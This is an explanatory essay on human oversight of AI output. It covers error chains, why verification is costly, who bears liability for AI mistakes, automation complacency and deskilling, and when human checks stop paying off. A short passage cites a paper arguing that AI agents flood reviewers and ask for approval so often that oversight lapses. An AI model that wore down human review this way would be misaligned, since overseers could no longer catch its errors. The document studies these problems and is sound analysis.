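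The model exaggerates the gap between the chain's 22.5 percent escaped-error rate and the 1.1 percent rate of the arrangement that costs 35.4, because it assumes that people who do a step by hand always get it right. If people got steps 1 and 2 right 95 percent of the time each, and nobody caught their errors, the second rate would be 10.7 percent, still only about half the chain's.

Improving the AI can raise the share of faulty output before lowering it. Demirer and colleagues consider steps 2 and 3 alone and assume that AI of quality α has a success rate of α¹¹ on the harder step and α on the easier one. When α is between 0.5 and about 0.92, a person does the hard step and AI does the easy one. Above that, the firm saves time by chaining the steps so that AI does both. With a checker who catches 90 percent of faults, the faulty share jumps at that point from under 1 percent to about 14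 percent, because the firm now relies on AI for a step that it still usually gets wrong. The share then falls as α rises, but it doesn't return to its earlier level until α exceeds 0.99. A firm that paid for its faulty output would wait longer before switching.

### When checking costs more than the work

Many firms don't pay the full cost of their faulty output, so they may have little reason to check it at all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the economy around this problem. Its argument applies to any system that works with little supervision, not only to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It compares the cost of automating a piece of work with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of automating falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying depends on human time and experience, and on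 how long it takes to learn whether the work was any good.

Work that is cheap to automate and affordable to verify is safe to hand over. Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect this zone to grow as AI systems take on longer and more consequential assignments. As support, they point out that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. The pattern fits the theory, but another possible explanation is that AI was good at those things first.

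Skipping the check can save a firm money. In an invented example, a careful reading of a draft costs a law office $200. One draft in ten has a serious fault and the reader catches 90 percent of them, so 100 readings cost $20,000 and prevent nine bad filings, or about $2,200 for each one prevented. If a bad filing costs the client $50,000, the reading is worth far more to the client than it costs. But if the office loses only $2,000 in fees and reputation, it saves money by not reading. Catalini and colleagues call the cost that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the faulty output looks fine when it arrives.

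Competition adds to the temptation. When a draft cost $1,000 to write, an office could save 17 percent of its costs by skipping the $200 reading. If software writes the draft for $10, skipping the reading saves 95 percent. A careful office can stay in business only if clients can tell that it is careful, and they often can't until something goes wrong.

Part of this theory is assumed rather than derived. Catalini and colleagues list the widening gap between what AI can do and what people can verify as a result, but it follows almost directly from their premises that computing keeps making automation cheaper and that human biology limits how cheap verification can get. If those premises hold, the hours available for checking limit how much trustworthy output an economy can produce, and firms will release unchecked work when somebody else bears enough of the loss.

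The premise about verification is the more doubtful one, because tools can also reduce the work of checking. Software that looks up every citation in a brief could save the lawyer most of an hour. Catalini and colleagues themselves want firms to invest in better monitoring of AI systems so that the same people can verify more work. But they warn against having AI check AI, because two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same faults and give everyone false confidence. Whether the gap widens, and how fast, depends on how much checking can be automated without these shared blind spots.

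Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation reduces the number of people who are able to check. In their account, people build expertise by doing routine work, so a firm that automates entry-level work also stops training its future checkers, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". In the law office, juniors who read thousands of documents learned what a misleading summary leaves out. Once software does the reading, juniors no longer learn this, even if the experienced lawyers still know it. Meanwhile, those lawyers have an incentive to write down what they know so that the firm can train the software on it, which the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse".

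An office that stops hiring juniors has just as many experienced lawyers the following year, so any rise in escaped errors would come much later, as those lawyers retire. The office might hope to replace them with lawyers trained elsewhere, but there will be few to hire if every office stops hiring juniors.

This part of the theory assumes that people learn to check work by doing it. Demirer and colleagues allow that checking AI output may require a different kind of knowledge from doing the work. If so, an office could train checkers directly, perhaps on old drafts with known faults. Catalini and colleagues expect AI-generated practice exercises to help people master a subject faster, which would make up for at least some of the lost experience.

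Until that happens, they expect firms to settle into what they call a "sandwich", in which people decide what they want, machines carry it out, and a shrinking group of people checks the results and accepts responsibility for them. A person can be left responsible for results without having the time or information to check them.

### Who takes the blame

The loss per mistake has so far meant the total damage from an error. The person who signs has a particular stake in how much of that damage falls on them, and law and public opinion can make that share large. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes accidents in which the human operator took the blame for a failure they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's cases, the operator protects the technological system's reputation by absorbing the blame.

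One of the cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the filter that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running. Nevertheless, early newspaper reports blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, "except for human failures". Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the public account largely passed over the designers, managers and regulators.

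Elish expects the same thing to happen with newer kinds of automation. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor it. When Elish wrote, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

Courts have recently punished several lawyers for filings that contained material invented by AI. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 such inventions in one lawyer's filings, fined the lawyer and referred the lawyer to the state bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing attorneys who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal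 after ChatGPT made up police testimony, one of a growing number of such cases, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

These penalties show who is held legally responsible for AI's mistakes, but not how often lawyers miss them. Courts and opposing parties found these errors, and nobody knows how many others they overlooked or how many filings lawyers checked properly.

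Nor do most of these cases fit Elish's description well. Any lawyer can look up a citation before filing, and one who doesn't has failed to use the control they had over the outcome. A Delaware case fits better. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules with a brief that cited authorities AI had invented. One of them, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and spared the local counsel, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. At least in this case, the court considered how much chance the signer had to check.

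An error midway through the process would be a harder test. Suppose the software misses the one document that would have won the case, and the lawyer signs a brief whose citations are all correct. The lawyer could have found the mistake only by searching the documents, which is the work the office bought the software to avoid. Holding the lawyer responsible would then be close to what Elish describes.

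One alternative is to make AI developers pay. Three members of the US House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes safety requirements for the most advanced AI models, with civil penalties for violations. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the later discussion draft goes further and would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

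The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt.

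The SAFE AI Act would probably do little for the lawyer who signs a bad brief. Liability for a model's actions against third parties seems better suited to an AI system that breaks into another company's computers, one of the dangers Jacobs cites, than to a draft that a lawyer has read and adopted. The lawyer would presumably still have a duty to the court.

One reason not to move all the liability to developers is that developers and checkers can both reduce faults, and each is likelier to do so if it bears some of the loss. In the three-step chain, a developer who raised the success rate of step 2 from 30 to 60 percent would cut the faulty share from 22.5 to 8.7 percent. A checker who halved the number of missed faults would cut it to 12.7 percent. A lawyer whose software supplier paid for every mistake would have less reason to look up the citations. But the developer can probably do more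 than the signer about a document lost in the middle of a chain.

The office that set up the work also decides how many steps to put in the chain, whether anyone looks at the results in between, and how long the lawyer has to read the draft. If the penalty for a bad filing falls only on the lawyer and the developer, the office still benefits from the time saved by removing the checks and has little reason to put them back.

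## The case that people get worse at the remaining step

The calculations so far have used a fixed detection rate, as if a lawyer who catches 80 percent of faulty drafts would do so whatever the software did. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators doubt this. They argue that automation makes people worse at noticing a machine's mistakes and at taking over from it, which would let more errors through.

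Worse checking raises the rate of escaped errors only if it outweighs the machine's improvement. In the invented law office, the lawyer misses 20 of the software's 100 faulty drafts a year, so 20 bad filings go out. Better software might produce only 50 faulty drafts, but if the lawyer has got used to clean drafts and catches only half of the faulty ones, 25 bad filings go out. If the software produces only ten faulty drafts, at most ten bad filings go out, even if the lawyer catches none.

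### What automation leaves people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, written mostly with chemical plants and power stations in mind. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that could not be automated, plus the job of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. An operator who has to take over is already dealing with something abnormal, which requires more skill than usual, but automation has reduced their practice. Later researchers have identified several separate reasons why operators do badly at taking over.

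One is complacency, which means checking an automatic system too little because it normally works. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier studies in which people supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, a computer aid diagnosed the fault, and people could check the diagnosis against the readings before accepting it. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it in one study and 75 percent in the other. Most of them had not looked at the readings that would have exposed the mistake, and people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip them. In a later experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in.

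People can also lose track of what the system is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who run a plant by hand have a mental picture of it that includes predictions and decisions as well as readings. This picture takes time to build, so some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift started. Someone who has only been watching doesn't have it when they suddenly have to act. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, adds that people remember their own actions better than a machine's, and that machines often don't show what they are doing or why. Similarly, a lawyer who receives a finished brief has to work out which parts of the argument are weak, which the lawyer who wrote it would already know.

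Skill also fades without use. In Bainbridge's account, an experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and may not know whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose successors would never learn the same skills.

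People tend to miss things that rarely happen. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An automatic alarm can alert them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Adding artificial failures would give operators more to find, but Bainbridge thought it would also destroy their trust in the system.

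These problems can persist as a machine improves, and some get worse. When a machine is more reliable, people have less reason to check it, fewer faults to find and fewer chances to practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training.

### A crash with working automation

Wickens lists the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 among the accidents in which people failed to cope with automation. The Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2014.

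The pilots were landing by sight in good weather, without the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway. They were too high. The pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that made the plane start climbing toward a preset altitude, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Together, these actions put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled the plane's speed, which the pilot did not realize. The speed fell from the intended 137 knots to about 103. The crew noticed at about 200 feet but did not try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, too late for the plane to climb away.

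The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to reliance on automation, along with expectation, workload and fatigue. It also found that the pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and throttle interacted, and criticized Boeing's documentation and the airline's training for explaining this badly. The airline encouraged pilots to use automation as fully as possible and did not encourage them to fly by hand on ordinary flights. Investigators thought more practice flying the 777 by hand would probably have helped the pilot notice the falling speed and add power.

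The throttle worked as designed, so the crew had to notice that it had stopped doing something they assumed it was still doing, rather than detect a malfunction. The accident illustrates how complacency, confusion about the system and lack of practice can combine, but we can't infer from it how common that combination is or how many accidents the same automation prevented.

### Evidence from 18 experiments

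More automation gives better results while it works and worse results when it fails. Wickens calls this general pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

They divided the path from information to action into four stages. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and administer it through a pump. Automation has a higher degree if it reaches a later stage or does more of the work within a stage. This ranks systems but doesn't measure how much more automated one is than another. It also gives no way to compare a system that does a lot at an early stage with one that does a little at a late stage, though none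 of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

The four researchers then ranked the results in each experiment, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed, and averaged it across experiments. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly reversed.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
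|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.242 |

The benefit in routine work is the clearest result, and the costs are less certain. More automation was associated with worse performance after a breakdown in five of nine experiments. It was associated with lower awareness in five of eleven and higher awareness in two. The average effect on awareness only just reached statistical significance. Because the method uses ranks, −0.337 doesn't measure how much worse people did, and a small but reliable loss would count the same as a catastrophic one.

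The harm seemed to increase most sharply when machines went from analyzing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation was that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, so they recommended leaving people some part in that choice wherever it matters that they can take over. For a law office, this would favor software that summarizes the documents over software that also picks the argument.

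However, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin, so the −0.90 estimate is very uncertain. In one of them, published by Manzey and colleagues in 2012, 56 engineering students ran the space capsule. The students with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to work without it, but complacency and the tendency to follow wrong advice appeared regardless of the degree of automation. Leaving the choice of action to people may therefore keep them ready to take over without making them any better at catching a wrong diagnosis, and catching mistakes is most of a reviewer's job.

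A robotics experiment that Wickens describes is more direct evidence for the boundary. People steered a simulated robot arm by hand, steered it by hand along a guidance line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow the line. The line was correct for six trials, but on the seventh it led the arm into a table, and the proximity warning failed too. People using the autopilot did best when the line was right and worst when it was wrong. Those who steered along the line by hand got some of the benefit when it was right and lost little when it was wrong.

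### Does it happen to professionals?

Most people in the 18 experiments were students with a few hours of training. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the experiments used anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, which used air traffic controllers, measured how well people did the main task after they had to take over, and it found no clear effect of the degree of automation.

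Another of the four, by Sarter and Schroeder, had a different result. According to Manzey and colleagues, it gave pilots in icing conditions an aid that either only diagnosed the problem or also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid made recommendations. The meta-analysis counted only the routine result from this experiment, so Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison understates the evidence from professionals.

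Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes from four simulator studies of nuclear control rooms, which they reanalyzed in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and the researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening. They found 17 likely cases, but concluded after expert review that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. In another, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not affect awareness, workload or the handling of failures, although most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed operators in crews.

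The strongest challenge is the experiment in Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation was associated with higher awareness, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction, and did not affect workload or how well the crews handled failures.

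Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested a failure in the plant, not in the automation. A valve stuck, but the software that guided the crews through the procedures kept working, and a working aid should help people deal with a stuck valve. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current readings. Eight crews in each condition might be too few to detect a difference, and the experiment had no measure of routine performance for comparison. The operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did fit the prediction.

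The reply is convincing on the main point. A lawyer's problem is that the software itself can be wrong, and this experiment didn't test that. But the reply doesn't show that the effect occurs in control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, also found advantages for high automation in a complex control task. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people when automation was highest. Trained crews may have habits that protect them, or the laboratory tasks may exaggerate the problem.

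### Endoscopists who got used to AI

A study of Polish doctors is the most discussed evidence that people lose skill when they work with modern AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at four clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy and used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

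The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, partway through the study. The clinics could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations nearly doubled. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. Detection also fell most at the clinics that had found the most adenomas beforehand, which could be partly a return to normal after an unusually good period. Even with AI switched on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only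 25.3 percent of patients, so either the AI made up for only part of a real loss or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays a further objection, that other measures did not fall significantly, though one would expect them to if the doctors had lost skill. This is only partly persuasive. The average number of adenomas found per examination did drop, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small for that drop to reach statistical significance. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same. If the doctors got worse, they seem to have missed mainly the less advanced growths.

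Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it, and 27.2 percent afterward. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent before AI to 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterward. Their before and after rates did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced group, the margin of error rules out a lasting fall in the odds of detection as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies measured different things.

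The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would suggest a lapse in attention more than a loss of skill. A doctor who expects help may look less carefully, then start looking carefully again once the help is gone for good. An office could fix inattention much more easily than lost expertise.

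### From control rooms to text and code

Some of Bainbridge's worries apply less well to a lawyer reading a draft. A pilot has seconds to work out what is happening, but a lawyer can set the draft aside, reread the sources or start again. Few office tasks depend on the fine timing that operators lose without practice. The half-hour limit was found in people watching for a signal, but a reader searches a text actively, which probably holds attention better.

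Complacency carries over much more readily, since it requires only a machine that is usually right and a check that takes effort. A problem that Bainbridge thought impossible to solve also carries over. If a firm uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person can't verify each decision, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A program that passes its tests, or a brief that reads well, can look acceptable for reasons that have little to do with its correctness. Bainbridge suggested making the computer work in a way people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

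People who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, are in a position more like that of control-room operators. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce actions and text faster than anyone can review them, and ask for permission so often that people stop reading what they approve. They apply Bainbridge's argument to programmers who lose familiarity with code they are supposed to review. Their case is plausible, but it is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, many about different kinds of AI, and it doesn't measure how many errors get past review.

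Showing people more of what a machine is doing might help, but perhaps less with agents. In an air traffic experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with controller experience used an aid that eventually recommended steering a plane into the path of another. Those who also had a display of the planes' altitudes coped much better with this failure, the aid's first. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) found similar benefits for automation of individual plant components, but could not reproduce them for automation that carried out procedures itself, which is closer to what an agent does.

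Evidence on skill in office work is recent and mixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people doing arithmetic and reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so this looks like a loss of effort, as the Polish result may be. People who are still learning may lose more. In a study of 52 novice software engineers by Shen and Tamkin, described in *Brainrot* (2026), those who had AI help were worse afterward at reading and debugging code, the skills they would need to review it.

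*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews studies of tasks that are more like checking. In one study, people judged claims more accurately with AI help, but their accuracy on new claims they judged immediately after using it declined over several weeks. Another study found no later loss of skill.

Reviewing AI output should also become more like monitoring a cockpit as AI improves. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affects people's trust in an aid more strongly than a run of good results does. A reviewer who finds an invented citation every week has regular reason to stay suspicious, but one who has found nothing for a year is in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operator, watching a system that rarely fails.

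## The case that the remaining human judgment comes to matter less

If a system rarely fails, it may not matter much that people check it badly. This is the simplest reason to expect the stakes of human judgment to fall as machines improve, and it applies wherever the person is a backstop. A check does some good only if the machine has made a mistake, the person notices it, and the mistake would have cost something. The expected value of one check is therefore

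machine's error rate · detection rate · loss from a fault that gets through

In the invented law office, 10 percent of drafts contain a serious fault and the lawyer catches 80 percent of them. If a bad filing costs the client $50,000, each reading is worth 0.10 · 0.80 · $50,000, or $4,000. If better software cuts the error rate to 1 percent, each reading is worth $400. The value of care also falls by 90 percent, because catching one more of every hundred faults now saves $5 per draft instead of $50. For a needed step, such as choosing the argument, better software instead makes care more valuable.

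Each mistake still costs $50,000. Escaped errors fall from 2 percent of filings to 0.2 percent if the lawyer stays as alert as before. If a reading costs $200, it is no longer worthwhile once the error rate drops below 0.5 percent, even when the office counts the client's losses as its own.

The three factors may not change independently, though. The faults that remain in better software may be harder to spot, which makes each reading worth even less. But an office that trusts its software more may use it for bigger cases. If the clients then have ten times as much to lose, each reading is worth $4,000 again.

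### If output grows too

Better software also makes drafts cheaper, so the office may produce more of them. If it produces ten times as many at a tenth of the error rate, it has as many faulty drafts as before, and a lawyer who had an hour for each draft now has six minutes.

How much this matters depends on how quickly people find faults. If a reader finds the same fraction of the remaining faults each minute, and 80 percent of all the faults in an hour, they find only 15 percent in the first six minutes.

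| | Drafts a year | Faulty drafts | Faults caught | Bad filings | Share of filings that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, one lawyer | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2% |
| Better software, one lawyer | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Better software, ten times the output, one lawyer | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 85 | 0.85% |
| Better software, ten times the output, ten lawyers | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.2% |

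In the third row, each client is safer than under the old software, but the courts receive more than four times as many bad filings. Hiring nine more lawyers would prevent 65 of them. That would save about $360 per hour of reading, more than the $200 the hour costs. The office should therefore employ more people to check, even though each check is worth a tenth of what it used to be.

### Reducing review in stages

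A firm or regulator that accepts the backstop argument still has to decide when the machine has become reliable enough. One way to do this is to reduce human review in stages. In an invented example, a regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

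Only the approval stage can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. Later review can limit the harm, and checking a sample mostly shows whether the error rate has changed.

Error-free results from a few hundred patients can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients, the limit is 0.6 percent. Both figures assume that the physician catches every serious error. A test of this size may be good enough for acne creams, because a mistake would probably do little harm, but it would be a poor test for more dangerous drugs. A system that made a fatal mistake once in every 500 patients, on average, would have more than a one-in-three chance of making none in its first 500.

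### When the easier tasks are left over

Automation may also make human judgment matter less by taking over the difficult part of the job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two American office jobs that computers transformed.

| | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | 2018 | Workers, 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

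The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Software took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the tracking and price calculations and kept the counting and stocking. In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker must be able to do every remaining task. Removing the hardest task therefore lets more people into the job, which raises employment and lowers pay. If the easy tasks are removed instead, fewer people can do the job that is left, and pay rises.

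In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) tested this on 303 occupations. They counted a task as expert if its official description used rare words that belong to a particular field, and they compared descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. They report that when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent and employment fell. They acknowledge that accounting jobs may instead have been lost because more productive clerks met all the demand for their work.

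AI may be removing the harder tasks. Anthropic (2026) estimated that the tasks people bring to Claude need 14.4 years of education on average, compared with 13.2 across the economy. Removing those tasks would leave the average job less skilled. Travel agents, for example, would lose the complicated planning and keep the routine ticket buying, according to the full report. Real estate managers are among the few who would keep the more skilled work.

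Anthropic doesn't predict that this will happen, and using AI for a task falls far short of handing it over. In the same data, mostly from a 2025 model, Claude succeeded, by its own assessment, at 66 percent of tasks that require a college degree. Someone has to recognize the failures, which probably takes much of the expertise needed to do the task.

Low pay shows that an employer can easily find someone to do the work, not that the stakes are low. If an inventory clerk miscounts the stock, even good software will order the wrong amount. But an employer gains less from hiring a better worker when the task is easy. If almost everybody counts correctly, there is little reason to pay extra for the best counter.

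### When machines can do every task

The argument that human work becomes more valuable assumes that machines can't do the remaining task. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, models what happens when they can. In his model, a task has two parts, and more of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other. Within each part, people and machines are substitutes if machines can do that part.

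In this simplified version, the elasticity of substitution between the two parts is 0.5 and the amount of human work is fixed at 1. The human share is the fraction of total income that goes to people if markets are competitive.

| Machine capacity | Output if machines can do one part | Human share | Output if machines can do both | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
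| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 5.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 50.5 | 1% |

If machines can do only one part, output stays below 2 however many machines there are, because human work is the bottleneck. People's total pay rises from 0.5 to 1.96. If machines can do both parts, output keeps growing and pay stays at 0.5. Care is also worth less in the second case. With a machine capacity of 100, 1 percent more human work would raise output by about 1 percent in the first case and by a hundredth of a percent in the second.

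Growiec illustrates the switch with photography. Kodak employed up to 145,300 people while it automated parts of its business. A team of fifteen founded Instagram, which lets people share pictures without any employee taking part. The comparison is loose, since Instagram's users take the pictures themselves and other companies make their cameras.

Growiec's result depends on machines being able to do every essential part, including any new ones that people invent. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by complexity and finds that wages can rise forever if complexity has no limit and enough hard tasks always remain. If complexity has a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages also collapse if hard tasks exist but are too few.

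Machines have not reached that point for some office work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. But the better of the two models in the title averaged about 82 percent, so this is weak evidence that the work will need people for long.

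The law may also require a person to keep doing a task that a machine could do. If software could do every part of a filing as well as any lawyer, a court might still require a lawyer's signature. The signature would then determine who is responsible for the filing but have little effect on its quality.

### How much accuracy is worth buying

Even when full automation is possible, it may cost more than it saves. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat accuracy as something a firm buys. More data, larger models and longer training improve an AI system with diminishing returns, so the last few points of accuracy are extremely expensive. The firm stops when the next improvement would cost more than the labor it would save, and people do the remaining work. In radiology, for example, AI might narrow a long list of possible findings to a few, and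 the radiologist would choose among them.

In an invented example, a firm pays people $1 million a year to do a task. An AI system costs $100,000 a year if it leaves them a tenth of the work and $1 million if it leaves them a hundredth, because its price rises tenfold whenever the human share shrinks tenfold. The firm spends least by leaving people a tenth, for a total of $200,000 a year. At these prices, a firm that spends less than $40,000 a year on the task wouldn't automate any of it. But if 100 firms that each spend $1 million share one system and split its cost, they spend least by leaving people a hundredth.

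Li and colleagues estimate how much automation is worthwhile for 420 computer vision tasks in 263 American occupations. If each firm builds its own system, only about 11 percent of the work, measured by pay, is worth automating, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. If all firms share systems, that proportion rises substantially, and the systems they adopt usually do the large majority of the task. General-purpose models such as Claude are closer to the shared case, since their developers already spread the cost over many customers. Partial automation could therefore last indefinitely while the human part becomes very small.

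In this model, firms keep people because people supply the last few points of accuracy more cheaply than a better machine would. Their judgment is therefore worth no more than a better machine would cost, and that limit falls as AI gets cheaper.

However, the model counts only the labor that AI saves. A hospital might pay for a system more accurate than any radiologist because missed tumors do so much harm, even if it saved no labor. Li and colleagues leave out this benefit, arguing that costs rise so steeply with accuracy that a system as good as a person will usually pay for itself long before a better one does. The people in their model also resolve only the uncertainty that the AI leaves. Finding cases where the AI is confident but wrong is a different job, and the estimates don't measure its value.

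### From checking output to writing specifications

Human judgment may also move earlier in the work. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, argues that software teams should discuss a design before anyone builds it, automate whatever tests they can, and have people review only unusual or risky changes. Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that AI agents that write ten times as much code achieve little if all of it has to wait for a senior engineer.

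Formal verification takes this furthest. Someone writes a specification, which states exactly what a program must do, and a mathematical proof shows that the program does it for every permitted input. A small, trusted program called a proof checker then checks each step of the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the AI writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker rejects it and the AI tries again.

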